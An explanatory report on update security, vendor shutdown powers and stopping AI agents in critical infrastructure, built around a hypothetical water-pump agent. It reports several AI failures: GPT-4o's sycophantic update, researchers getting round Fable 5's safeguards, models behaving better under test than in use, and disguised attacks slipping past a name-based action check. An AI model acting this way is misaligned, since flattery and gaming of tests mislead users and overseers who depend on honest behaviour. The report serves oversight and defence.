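A staged rollout limits how far an honest mistake spreads. The pump agent's vendor might send an update to two utilities on Monday, to twenty on Wednesday and to the other 178 a week later. If pumps start to fail on Monday night, the vendor stops the rollout, and 198 utilities never receive the fault. CrowdStrike introduced staged rollouts for its rapid updates after the outage, according to CRN's *CrowdStrike*. Dark Reading's *CrowdStrike Will Give Customers Control Over Falcon Sensor Updates* reports that CrowdStrike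 also gave customers more control over when they receive these updates.

Each stage of a rollout has to last long enough for a fault to appear. CrowdStrike's file crashed computers within minutes, so even an hour's trial on a small group would have exposed the fault. The hidden code in SolarWinds' updates stayed inactive for up to two weeks, longer than many staged rollouts last. A fault that affects pumps only in a heatwave could pass every stage of a rollout that ends before summer.

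How well staging limits the damage also depends on who controls it. If only the vendor's servers enforce the schedule, an intruder there can skip it and send the update to every customer at once. A waiting period enforced by each utility's own equipment would survive such an attack, but it would also delay urgent fixes unless the utility could shorten it.

When a bad update gets through, rolling back to the previous version is often the quickest repair. This is possible only if the system has kept a working copy and can still start. Uptane's standard recommends making a backup before installation, but some vehicle computers don't have enough storage for one.

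Attackers may also try to use rollback to return a system to an old version with a known flaw. Uptane prevents this by giving each version a number called a *release counter*. A computer rejects any software with a lower counter than its current version.

Suppose versions 7 and 8 of the brake software both have counter 3. If version 8 is faulty, the manufacturer can return to version 7. Version 9 then closes a dangerous security hole, so the manufacturer gives it counter 4, and cars that have installed it will reject both older versions. If version 9 makes the brakes slow, the manufacturer has to write version 10 or use its offline keys to approve version 8 again with a higher counter, which would bring back the security hole.

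A manufacturer could avoid this problem by never raising the counter, but the guide advises against it, because an attacker who broke into the director could then bring back any old version still in the image repository. Raising the counter only for serious security fixes is a good compromise.

### A signature does not prove that an update is good

A signature shows that the holder of a key approved a file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the file works or that the key's holder means well. It would not, for example, stop a vendor from deliberately disabling its own product. Uptane's standard expressly excludes from its scope attacks that hide malicious software inside a trusted package, as the SolarWinds attack did.

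Stronger signing would therefore have prevented few of the five failures:

| Case | Would stronger signing have helped? | What else could have limited the damage |
|---|---|---|
| NotPetya | Perhaps, with keys that the attackers could not reach | Separate networks for each country; earlier Windows updates |
| SolarWinds | No; the company signed the infected version | Checks on how the company built the software; blocking Orion's access to the internet |
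| Viasat | Only if the modems had also required it for management commands | Limits on commands to many modems at once; backup links for the turbines |
| CrowdStrike | No; the file was genuine | Staged rollout; customer control over every kind of update |
| Amazon Q | No; AWS released the version itself | Narrower access keys; human review; tighter permissions for the agent |

Uptane's guide recommends a system called in-toto as a partial remedy for attacks like the one on SolarWinds. In-toto requires a signed record of each step in making the software, such as writing, building and testing it, so the manufacturer can check that only authorised people or machines carried out each step. Code secretly added between two steps should show up as a mismatch. In-toto doesn't catch mistakes by authorised programmers, because the records will still be in order.

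The operator's signature has the same limit. If a utility's computer signs every update automatically, an attacker who controls the vendor's channel will get that signature too. The signature adds protection only if engineers have tested the update on equipment like their own, under conditions including a hot afternoon with a reservoir running low. Small waterworks that cannot run such tests could share a laboratory and still keep their own signing keys.

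## What if the vendor or its government uses the off switch?

A vendor that controls the update channel can disable its product, alter it or stop supporting it, and a government may be able to order the vendor to do so. Signing updates doesn't prevent this, but operators can protect themselves by running the software on their own equipment or by checking whatever the vendor sends before it takes effect. But these measures also delay repairs, and they can keep a vendor from stopping a product it has found to be dangerous.

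### Four reasons to switch something off

Suppose the pump agent stops working at all 200 utilities on a Friday evening. The vendor could have any of four reasons:

| Reason | In the pump case | Likely warning |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial dispute | The vendor says a reseller had no right to sell the agent in this country | Weeks, if the contract requires notice |
| Safety decision | The model developer learns that forged sensor readings can make the agent empty a reservoir | Minutes or hours |
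| Sanctions or a court order | A government bars exports of the model, or a court finds that it infringes a patent | Possibly none |
| State coercion | A government secretly orders the vendor to disable the agents during a conflict | None |

A utility should welcome a shutdown ordered for safety reasons and would want to block one ordered by a hostile government, but its operators cannot at first tell the two apart. A device that blocked every remote shutdown would prevent a hostile government from turning off the agent, but it would also keep the agent running after the developer had found that the agent could empty a reservoir.

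Altering the agent could do more harm than disabling it, because staff would notice within minutes that it had stopped but might take months to notice that it was keeping the reservoirs slightly too low. If the vendor only withdraws support, the pumps keep running, but the agent gets no more security fixes.

### The Yutong buses in Norway

Ruter organises public transport in Oslo and the surrounding county of Akershus. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* describes its 2025 test of two electric buses inside a mountain, where outside signals could not reach them. One was a new bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong, and the other was a three-year-old bus from the Dutch manufacturer VDL.

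Unlike the VDL bus, the Yutong bus could receive over-the-air updates. Fortune (2025) reported that Yutong had access to the bus's control systems for updates and diagnostics. According to ScandAsia, this access included the battery and power management systems, so Yutong could in theory stop the bus. The cameras had no internet connection, so they could not send pictures.

Ruter stressed that it had no evidence of Yutong misusing this access. The comparison is also weak evidence about Chinese manufacturers in particular, because the Dutch VDL bus was older and had no wireless updates. A new European bus with over-the-air updates might have the same weakness. The VDL bus avoids it, but a technician has to connect to the bus physically for every software change.

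Yutong replied that remote control was "technically impossible", according to Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*. It said it updates buses only with the operator's explicit approval, and that these updates affect comfort, display and diagnostic functions but not the systems that control the vehicle. It keeps data from European buses on servers in Frankfurt.

Yutong described how it uses the connection, while Ruter described what the connection might allow. Yutong's assurance is strong only if the bus itself enforces the operator's approval. If the approval is only recorded on Yutong's servers, the operator has to trust Yutong to respect it.

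Ruter kept the buses and set out to control their outside connections. Sustainable Bus' *Ruter identifies cybersecurity risks in connected electric buses during tests* reports that the bus's critical systems have few links to one another, so Ruter can cut the bus off from outside contact and check updates before they take effect. Particle.news' *Oslo Probe Finds Remote Access on Chinese E-Buses, Triggering Fixes and Reviews*, a summary of other outlets' reporting, puts the number of Yutong buses in Norway at about 850. It also reports that Ruter informed the transport ministry and planned local firewalls and stricter purchasing rules.

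The Danish transport company Movia began reviewing its risk assessments, according to Newsday. In Britain, the Department for Transport said in November 2025 that it was looking into the matter with the National Cyber Security Centre. Neither response involved taking buses out of service.

### The solar inverters that stopped

An inverter turns the direct current from solar panels into the alternating current that a house uses. In November 2024, some inverters in the United States stopped working and displayed a message telling their owners to contact the dealer. They contained hardware and software from the Chinese company Deye, according to heise online's *Photovoltaics*. BornCity's *Deye deactivates solar inverters in USA, UK and Pakistan* also reported cases in the UK and Pakistan.

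The cause was apparently commercial. The American company Sol-Ark sells inverters based on Deye's technology, and the messages referred to exclusivity agreements, according to a statement by its competitor EG4 Electronics (2024). The owners had probably bought inverters that Deye did not intend for the American market. Sol-Ark said it had no control over Deye's actions and offered owners discounted replacements.

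Deye told heise online that only "a few inverters" had shown a message and that it had not remotely controlled or affected any of them. But BornCity reported that Deye inverters without an internet connection would continue to work. This suggests that either Deye sent a command or the inverters checked online whether they were allowed to run. If they checked automatically, Deye's denial could be literally true, although its software would still have cut off the owners' power.

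The owners were not parties to any exclusivity agreement. A water utility could be in the same position if it bought its pump agent through an integrator that later fell out with the vendor.

### Laws against foreign remote access

In November 2024, Lithuania's parliament passed a law barring companies from countries it regards as threats, including China, from remotely controlling solar, wind and battery installations above 100 kilowatts. The law has applied to new installations since May 2025 and to existing ones since May 2026. The owner of a solar farm can keep its Chinese inverters, but has to find someone else to do the remote repairs that the manufacturer used to do.

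The threshold exempts household systems, but these can matter when there are many of them. If 20,000 homes have 10-kilowatt inverters from the same manufacturer, that manufacturer could switch off 200 megawatts, as much as a medium-sized power station produces.

The United States has restricted the equipment itself. Its communications regulator, the FCC, has added foreign-produced inverters to its list of equipment it considers a security risk, according to SunSpec's *How SunSpec Certifications Can Support FCC Compliance*. An inverter counts as domestic only if it is made in the United States and American components account for at least 65 per cent of its component costs, rising to 75 per cent in 2029. A listing generally keeps new models off the market but does not remove installed equipment, so the rule does little about existing update channels. It also excludes inverters from allies such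 as Germany.

In January 2026 the European Commission proposed a revised Cybersecurity Act that would let the EU restrict high-risk suppliers in critical sectors, with stricter rules for mobile phone networks. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must agree on it before it becomes law.

Rules based on a supplier's nationality cover state coercion, but not a commercial dispute with a domestic vendor. They also assume that governments can predict which countries will cause trouble.

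### Can a developer switch off a model that someone else runs?

In 2026 this question became part of a legal dispute between the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, and the AI company Anthropic. The department used Anthropic's model, Claude, under terms that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to drop either restriction. On 3 March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk.

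The Defense Department argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during military operations if it felt the department had crossed its "red lines" (quoted in Engadget's *Defense Department says Anthropic poses 'unacceptable risk' to national security*). In a declaration on 17 March, Under Secretary Emil Michael called such interference reasonably likely.

Anthropic answered in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) that once a partner company has deployed Claude on the department's secure systems, Anthropic cannot see how the department uses it, change it or turn it off. It says it can influence the model only before deployment and has no technical means of enforcing its contractual restrictions on use on those systems.

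The department then changed its argument. Michael's next declaration, a week after the first, dealt only with the risk from new versions of the model. The government later told the court that its concern was a "poisoned" update, not real-time access, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

In that order, on 27 August, Judge Rita Lin found that nobody had rebutted Anthropic's evidence about access. She noted that the department and its cloud providers test each new model before approving it, and that many other technology vendors could also try to hide unwanted functions in an update. She ruled that the designation was unlawful and that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism.

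Lin's point about other vendors is important for infrastructure because an operator that runs its own copy of a model is safe from a sudden shutdown but still gets the next version from the same developer. Testing that version reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, since a model could pass every test and misbehave only after a certain date.

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objects that the decision gives too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vendor of critical AI keeps control over lawful uses. An operator does need to know in advance what its software will do, and a vendor can restrict what the software does without an off switch. In 2025, for example, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests. According to Lin's order, Anthropic worked with the government and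 other companies to fix this, and nothing indicated malice. Running a local copy of a model would not remove such refusals if the developer had trained them into it.

Anthropic won under the first law, but Hegseth had also used a second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Anthropic challenged that designation in a different court, and on 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld it by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the department's view of the risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably grant it.

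### An order that cut off every customer

A hosted model is much easier to switch off. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a government order to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two models it had released three days earlier. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans.

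The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software flaws. Anthropic complied but called the problem minor, since other public models could find the same flaws. Anthropic accepted in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent legal process with a technical basis.

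Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, although it also blocks harmless requests more often. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and general access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after 19 days.

The order combined two of the four reasons in the table, since the government used export law to deal with what it saw as a safety problem. A utility abroad whose pump agent relied on Fable 5 would have lost the model without notice, even if it had paid its bills and its own regulator had no concerns. Some allied governments had been using Mythos to look for weaknesses in critical systems, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

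Just Security also points out that the United States had wanted protection from the kind of interruption it imposed on its allies. A week before that interruption, a US presidential memorandum had called for contract clauses or other means to prevent any company from disabling or materially changing, without government approval, AI that American national security staff depend on.

### What protection costs

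Every remedy makes some interruptions less likely, but most of them also weaken the vendor's ability to help:

| Remedy | Works best against | Effect on repairs | Effect on safety stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local hosting | Remote shutdown; unannounced changes | The operator has to install every fix | The developer can only send a warning |
| Escrow of software and keys | Bankruptcy; withdrawal of support | None until release; afterwards the operator needs its own programmers | None until release; afterwards the vendor may be unable to stop the product |
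| Notice in the contract | Commercial disputes; planned retirement of a model | None | Dangerous delay, unless the contract exempts emergencies |
| Gateway that the operator controls | Updates and commands that the operator has not approved | Fixes wait for inspection | Stop commands may wait too |
| Ban on remote access or equipment | Coercion by a hostile state | The manufacturer can no longer repair remotely, or the operator has to replace the equipment | The manufacturer can no longer stop it remotely |

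**Local hosting** gives the strongest protection against a sudden shutdown, but it can delay updates. Anthropic could add its new filter to the hosted Fable 5 once, for all users. If 200 utilities ran their own copies, each would have to install the filter itself, and some would be late. Many developers also refuse to hand over their best models. A utility can instead download an open-weight model, which anyone may run, and scheduling pumps probably doesn't require the most capable model.

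Under **escrow**, a third party keeps a copy of the software and releases it to the operator if an agreed event occurs, such as the vendor's bankruptcy. For an AI agent, the deposit would have to include the model weights, instructions and surrounding code, and the vendor would have to update it with every release. An agent's vendor often can't deposit the weights because they belong to the model developer.

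If one utility received the vendor's own signing key from escrow, it could sign updates for the other 199. A safer agreement would let each utility install its own key in place of the vendor's, but only on its own equipment. The escrow company should also be outside the vendor's country, since an export order might otherwise bind both.

**Contractual notice** costs little, and the notice period should depend on how long it takes to replace the product. The Department of Defense gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, so 30 days would probably be too short for a small utility. The contract can also give the operator the right to disable AI features itself, which official guidance recommends. But no contract can make a vendor ignore an order like the one in June, and a secret order to sabotage the product would come without notice.

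**A gateway** is a computer that all traffic between the vendor and the plant has to pass through. It should block everything except approved connections. According to heise online's *Balcony power plants*, an automatic Deye update left some small solar inverters unable to supply electricity, even where owners had blocked a particular internet address. The operator also has to understand the files it inspects, which is difficult if the vendor encrypts them. If a developer changes a model hosted on its own servers, the gateway can detect the change only through the model's answers.

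Operators that use hosted models can also keep a second model tested and ready. Anthropic's other models stayed available in June, so a customer that had already tested one of them could have switched the same evening. A model from a developer in another country would protect against more kinds of government order. The operator would have to test both models again whenever it changed the agent, but it would not have to give up any repairs or safety stops.

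## How does updating an AI agent differ from updating a vehicle?

A manufacturer updates a vehicle by installing a software package on an identifiable car. An AI agent can change without anyone installing anything, because its model may run on another company's servers and its instructions, tools and memory affect its behaviour. This makes it harder to know which version of an agent is running, to test a new version and to keep an old one. The vehicle rules fit much better if the operator runs a fixed copy of the model on its own equipment.

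### Changes that nobody installs

Suppose the pump agent uses a hosted model, and the cloud company replaces that model overnight. The agent now starts the pumps later in the day, although no file on the utility's computer has changed. The signature checks described for vehicles would not detect this change, because the utility received no update package to check.

Cloud companies routinely make such replacements. On 31 March 2026 Microsoft, which rents out other developers' models, retired two 2024 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o and moved standard deployments to the newer GPT-5.1. Customers can choose to be upgraded when Microsoft sets a new default version, only when their current version is retired, or never. Deployments set to never upgrade stop working on the retirement date.

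Microsoft publishes its schedule in advance and emails the owners of the affected accounts. But when the vendor owns the account, the utility learns of the change only if the vendor forwards the email.

An agent's behavior can also change while its model stays the same, such as when the vendor edits its instructions or when someone rewrites the description of a tool it can use. ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often, so a weather company could get more of an agent's requests by rewriting its tool's description. A car's navigation also responds to outside traffic data, but its steering software normally stays the same until someone updates it.

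### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o in its chatbot, ChatGPT. The new version turned out to flatter people, confirm their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
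|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI starts to release the update |
| Friday 25 April | It completes the release and begins to monitor usage and feedback |
| Sunday 27 April | It concludes that the model's behaviour is unacceptable and, late that night, edits the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem |
| Monday 28 April | It starts to restore the previous version, which takes about 24 hours |
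| Friday 2 May | It publishes a detailed explanation |

OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company initially assessed that the changes together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery. Users' ratings probably made this worse, since people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them.

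The update had passed OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it first seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. It later said this was "the wrong call" and that it would block future releases over behaviour problems even when the measurements looked good.

This is a serious problem for staged rollouts, which catch only the faults that somebody notices or measures. If an update made the pump agent run the reservoirs lower, the first twenty utilities might notice only their smaller electricity bills and recommend the update to everyone else.

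Because OpenAI hosts ChatGPT, it was able to restore the old version for all users without any work on their part, whereas CrowdStrike's customers had to repair many computers by hand. But ChatGPT's users had no say in the update, and OpenAI had not announced it beforehand because it expected the effect to be subtle. OpenAI's quickest remedy was to edit the instructions, which is good evidence that such an edit should count as an update.

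### Which version is running?

The RXSWIN, the identifier that links a car's software to its approval, works because the manufacturer can list the software versions behind it and an inspector can read it from the car. A similar identifier for the pump agent could combine a record of each part into a single hash, so that a change to any recorded part would produce a new value:

| Part | What the identifier would record | What it would miss |
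|---|---|---|
| Model weights | A hash of the weights or, for a hosted model, the developer's name for the version | Changes that the developer makes without changing the name |
| Instructions | The full text, including any that the vendor adds | Instructions hidden in documents that the agent reads |
| Tools | Each tool's version and description | Changes to an outside service behind the tool |
| Permissions | Everything the agent can read or operate, with limits | Harmful combinations of permitted actions |
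| Safety filters | The version and settings of each filter | Filters that the developer changes on its own servers |
| Surrounding code | A hash of every file | Very little, since this is ordinary software |

The utility can't calculate a hash of a hosted model's weights because it never receives them, so it has to trust that a model with the same name still has the same weights. Microsoft says the weights of its generally available models are fixed, but those of its "preview" models may change.

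The utility could also ask the model a set of test questions every morning and check whether the answers have changed. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) tried this kind of check in *Governable Individuals*, using 24 questions about how an agent should behave. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which come from different companies, gave identical answers to all 24. Harder questions might well have separated them, but a fixed set can reveal only the differences it covers.

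Memory is even harder to handle. The pump agent might note that one reservoir empties quickly on hot days and start its pumps earlier next time. If the identifier includes such notes, it changes constantly and nobody can compare it with an approved value. If it leaves them out, two agents with the same identifier can behave quite differently after a year at different utilities.

An agent can change a great deal by learning after deployment. ASPIRE, a robot agent from the chip company NVIDIA, writes new skills as programs and keeps those that pass testing. Qin and colleagues report that this raised its success rate on unfamiliar long tasks from 4 to 31 per cent without human involvement. An inspector would learn little about such an agent from the version number it had at delivery.

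Qin and colleagues propose identifying a learning robot by its limits instead of its software. The operator writes a document listing the robot's purpose, prohibitions, permissions, permitted tools and who may update it, then takes a hash of the document. The robot can learn within these limits without changing the hash. Any change that would widen the limits, including a change of model supplier, needs the operator's signature and produces a new hash.

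For the pump agent, "start pump 2 earlier on hot days" would be ordinary learning, but "ignore the pressure limit when demand is high" would need a signature. Similarly, a car's RXSWIN stays the same through bug fixes that do not affect the car's approval.

Separate software has to enforce the limits by checking each action before it takes effect. In the researchers' tests, a check based only on the names of actions let through 75 per cent of 32 disguised attacks, while one that traced what each action touched let through none. The researchers wrote the attacks and built the system, so this result shows only that the method can work. They also accept that no check can be fully reliable for every possible action. The pump agent is a favourable case because it needs only a short list of pump commands.

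The agent could still get worse within its limits, for example by holding every reservoir at 61 per cent when the minimum is 60. A utility would therefore need two identifiers. One would cover the approved limits and change rarely. The other would cover every part in the table. The utility would store this second identifier with dated copies of the agent's memory so that investigators could reconstruct what was running at the time of an accident.

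### Why a passed test proves less

Engineers check an update with regression tests, which rerun old test cases to see whether the update has broken anything. Conventional steering software should give the same output whenever it receives the same inputs in the same state, so passing a test case once is largely enough to verify it. ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that an AI agent may act differently even when its prompts appear identical. Model output is partly random, and small differences in context can also change it.

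Suppose a new version of the pump agent makes a dangerous choice once in every 1,000 decisions, independently each time. The chance that it passes 100 test runs without a mistake is:

0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905

So the utility would miss the fault about nine times out of ten. It would need nearly 3,000 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. If the agent makes a decision every five minutes, or 288 a day, it would make the dangerous choice about twice a week in normal operation.

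Customers also have less control over this variation than they used to. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, on 21 October 2026 the company released a version of its programming interface that no longer accepts "temperature" and two related settings, which adjust how random a model's output is. Anthropic recommends guiding the model through its prompt instead.

An AI agent's possible inputs are also harder to specify than a vehicle controller's. A steering controller receives a limited set of measurements, such as speed and the force on the wheel, and engineers know the plausible range of each. The pump agent might read maintenance notes, weather warnings and staff messages, and nobody can list every sentence these might contain.

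ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that an agent may also behave better during a test than in normal use. Cars have done this too. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million of its diesel cars contained software that could recognise an emissions test and change how the engine ran. Its engineers wrote that software deliberately, and investigators could look for it in the code. A model can learn similar behaviour in training without anyone intending it, and its weights are far harder to inspect than code.

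The agencies recommend varying the conditions and timing of tests. A utility can also feed live data to the new version and record its decisions while the old version keeps control of the pumps. The agent then has fewer clues that it is being tested.

They also advise keeping a way to return to known good behaviour. If an agent has a memory, the utility has to restore the matching memory along with the old model, because nobody has tested last month's model with this month's memory.

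### Models retire long before pumps do

A utility can often *pin* a hosted model, which means staying on one dated version while newer ones come out. This keeps the model stable only until the developer or cloud company retires that version, so the utility can delay an update but not refuse it.

Companies differ in how much notice they give before retiring a model. OpenAI's minimum notice depends on the type of model, while Microsoft sets a model's retirement date on the day it launches.

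| Company | Normal minimum notice | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 60 days for publicly released models | Some cloud partners set their own dates |
| OpenAI | 6 months for generally available models; 3 months for specialised versions; as little as 2 weeks for previews | Less if safety or legal compliance requires it |
| Microsoft | Retirement normally 18 months after launch, with a reminder at least 60 days before | Emergency retirement for security or compliance; 30 days' notice for previews |

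Industrial equipment lasts much longer than any of these models. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, gives a typical life of 10 to 15 years, and more than 20 for some systems. If each model lasted 18 months, a pump controller that lasts 15 years would outlast ten of them. A car keeps running its installed software even if the manufacturer stops supporting it, but requests to a retired hosted model fail.

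Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, dated 29 September 2025, is a recent example. Anthropic announced its retirement on 30 September 2026 and withdrew it 61 days later, on 30 November. During that time, a utility in the northern hemisphere could have tested the replacement in summer conditions only by replaying old data.

Published minimum notice periods are not a complete guide. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027, giving three months' notice rather than six. When a model is retired also depends on the company hosting it. Microsoft retired the August 2024 version of GPT-4o from its standard service in March 2026, more than nine months before OpenAI plans to shut down the same version.

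These periods fit badly with the way plants make changes. According to NIST, both the vendor and the user need to test an industrial update thoroughly, and the owner has to schedule any outage days or weeks ahead. A small waterworks might manage one such update within 60 days, but it would have to repeat the process roughly every year. It might also need new testing tools, because OpenAI set 30 November 2026 as the closing date for its system for evaluating models.

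OpenAI says some customers may be able to keep a retired model by paying for dedicated capacity. A utility that runs an open-weight model on its own computers avoids forced retirement. Either way, somebody still has to deal with flaws that researchers find in the old model.

### Approving changes in advance

If an agent changes often, a regulator can't examine every version. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a possible solution for medical devices that use AI. Normally, a manufacturer needs new permission for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety. Under a *predetermined change control plan*, the FDA reviews planned changes when it first reviews the device, and the manufacturer can then make them without applying again.

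Congress wrote these plans into law in December 2022. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which recommends three parts:

- **Description of modifications.** The manufacturer lists the specific changes it plans and the performance it expects from each.
- **Modification protocol.** It sets out how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release it. It fixes the pass marks in advance.
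- **Impact assessment.** It weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how it will reduce the risks.

The FDA's December 2024 guidance on planned changes to AI medical devices covers both changes that people make and changes that the software makes automatically as it learns. The manufacturer should test with data the model has never seen, generally from different sites. It should also tell users that the device has a change plan and describe each change. If the manufacturer does not follow the plan, the device generally becomes illegal to sell, and the FDA can seek a court injunction or seize the device.

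A plan for the pump agent might look like this, with purely illustrative figures:

| Planned change | Test | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly retraining of the demand forecast on new data | Replay the hottest weeks of the last three summers | Errors no larger than before; no reservoir below 60 per cent |
| New instructions on when to use cheap electricity | 3,000 simulated decisions, some with broken pumps or false sensor readings | No command that breaks a pressure limit |
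| Replacement of a retiring model | The same simulations, then 30 days on live data without control of the pumps | As above, and engineers accept every large difference from the old model |

The impact assessment would cover, for example, the risk that a retrained forecast underestimates demand in a record heatwave. It might require older automation to take over if any reservoir fell to 62 per cent. Lowering the 60 per cent limit or letting the agent control chlorine dosing would be outside the plan and need new approval.

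Monthly retraining fits this method well, because the vendor knows what will change and can measure whether the change worked. Replacing the model is much harder to plan. The FDA expects a plan to describe specific modifications, but Microsoft names a replacement only about 90 to 120 days before a model retires. A plan written two years earlier could describe the tests but not the model. A cautious regulator might reasonably want to see the test results before the agent ran any pumps.

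Pass marks can also miss problems. The GPT-4o update did well on the measurements OpenAI had chosen, so a plan based on them would have allowed it. The pump plan should therefore let an engineer stop a release if they think something is wrong, even if the agent has passed every test.

The European Union's AI Act addresses the same problem by requiring a new assessment of a high-risk system after a *substantial modification*. This is a change that the provider (roughly, the vendor) did not plan for in its original assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk AI or alters its intended purpose. If a system continues to learn, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented do not count as substantial modifications.

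The pump agent's monthly retraining could therefore go ahead without a new assessment if the vendor had described it at the start. But this is a weaker check than the FDA's, because the Act lets providers of high-risk AI in the water supply assess it themselves, so no outside body has to agree that the planned changes are safe.

The Act also holds anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system responsible as its provider. If the utility decided on its own to extend such an agent to chlorine dosing, the utility could take over the vendor's legal duties. Like Japan's permit rule for vehicles, this puts the duty on whoever makes the change. That is sensible for agents because a utility can alter one by typing a new sentence into its instructions.

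### Where the comparison holds

Much of an AI agent is ordinary software, so signing, staged rollouts and rollback work for that part much as they do for a car. Regulation 156 also sets the right test for a change, which is whether it affects something a regulator approved. Its treatment of configuration settings and dormant functions applies directly to an agent's instructions and permissions.

Driverless cars also rely on AI models, and their makers struggle to test for every situation on the road, so AI itself is not the main difference either. If each car carries a fixed copy of its driving model, an inspector can identify that copy, and it changes only when the manufacturer sends another. K-water's statistical models for its treatment plants are probably more like these fixed copies than like a chatbot on a distant server.

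A utility can make updating its pump agent more like updating a car by running the model locally, keeping the instructions in a signed file, and either clearing the agent's memory at fixed intervals or running it without memory. The utility would then know what was running and could refuse a new version indefinitely. However, it would bear the usual costs of local hosting and lose whatever the agent had learned from events such as the previous summer's heatwave.

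## How can an AI agent be stopped without stopping the service?

A utility can stop an AI agent without interrupting the service if something else is ready to run the equipment and staff can cut off the agent's commands from inside the plant. Cutting off the commands takes seconds. Handing over control is harder, because a pump or valve stays as the agent left it until somebody or something changes it.

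### When "off" is dangerous

Engineers call a design *fail-safe* if a failure puts the equipment into a state that harms nobody, usually by stopping it. A train's air brakes come on when the air pressure drops. A *fail-operational* design keeps doing its essential job after a failure, perhaps less well. An airliner can't stop in mid-air, so it carries several flight computers, and if one breaks, the others take over.

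A driverless car can often pull over, but a power grid has to match supply to demand from second to second. If a waterworks stops all its pumps, the hydrants eventually lose pressure and dirty groundwater can seep into leaking pipes.

A plant can combine the two designs. A valve that feeds fuel to a boiler should close when it loses its control signal, while a valve that supplies cooling water should open. In the pump case, the agent should be fail-safe, sending no more commands once something goes wrong, and the water supply should be fail-operational.

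### Stopping the pump agent, step by step

Suppose a shift worker sees a reservoir's water level falling on a hot afternoon while the agent keeps the pumps off. Stopping the agent in an orderly way takes seven steps, some of which overlap. The times are rough illustrations.

| Step | Who can do it | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| Block new commands | Staff on shift, with a switch in the plant's control system | Seconds |
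| Revoke the agent's credentials | Utility engineers for accounts at the plant; the vendor or cloud company for the rest | Minutes with a prepared list; perhaps days without one |
| Hold or complete actions under way | Local controllers; staff in doubtful cases | Seconds to minutes |
| Hand over control | Older automation, or staff in the control room or at the pumps | About a minute for automation; up to an hour if somebody has to drive there |
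| Check the physical state | Staff at the site | About an hour |
| Preserve the logs | Utility; vendor and model developer for records on their servers | The same day |
| Decide on a restart | Whoever holds that power, with advice from engineers | Days or weeks |

The switch in the first step should act on the controllers that receive the agent's commands, so that they ignore whatever it sends. The agent must not have permission to change the switch back.

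Credentials are the passwords and keys that let the agent into other systems. It may have separate ones for the pump controllers, the plant's stored data and the weather service. Saul (2026), who manages the team at AWS that helps customers with security incidents, advises organisations to list these credentials and work out which parts they can isolate "without breaking production" before anything goes wrong.

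CISA and ASD's ACSC want logs to identify AI systems separately from people and ordinary machines. A separate account also makes the agent easier to stop. If the agent shares a login with the control-room screens, revoking that login also locks out the staff who are supposed to take over.

The software company MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that works by blocking credentials. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, the switch can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account. A utility would need to know what else runs under the account before halting it.

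The utility should decide in advance which kinds of command to finish, freeze or reverse when the agent is stopped. Stopping a large pump abruptly can send a pressure wave through the pipes and burst them, so if the agent was slowing a pump down, the local controller should normally finish doing so. But if the agent has just opened a valve that drains the reservoir, staff need to close it again.

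The older automation can be very simple. It might start a pump when the reservoir falls to one level and stop it at a higher one, without forecasting demand or considering electricity prices. But someone has to keep it up to date. If the utility installs a new pump and configures only the agent to use it, the old program will not use that pump in an emergency.

The handover should also start automatically if the agent stops communicating. The agent could send the controllers a short signal every 20 seconds, and they could return to their own program after three missed signals. This works whether the developer has withdrawn the model or a digger has cut the cable. A hijacked agent could keep sending the signal, so the plant needs other triggers too.

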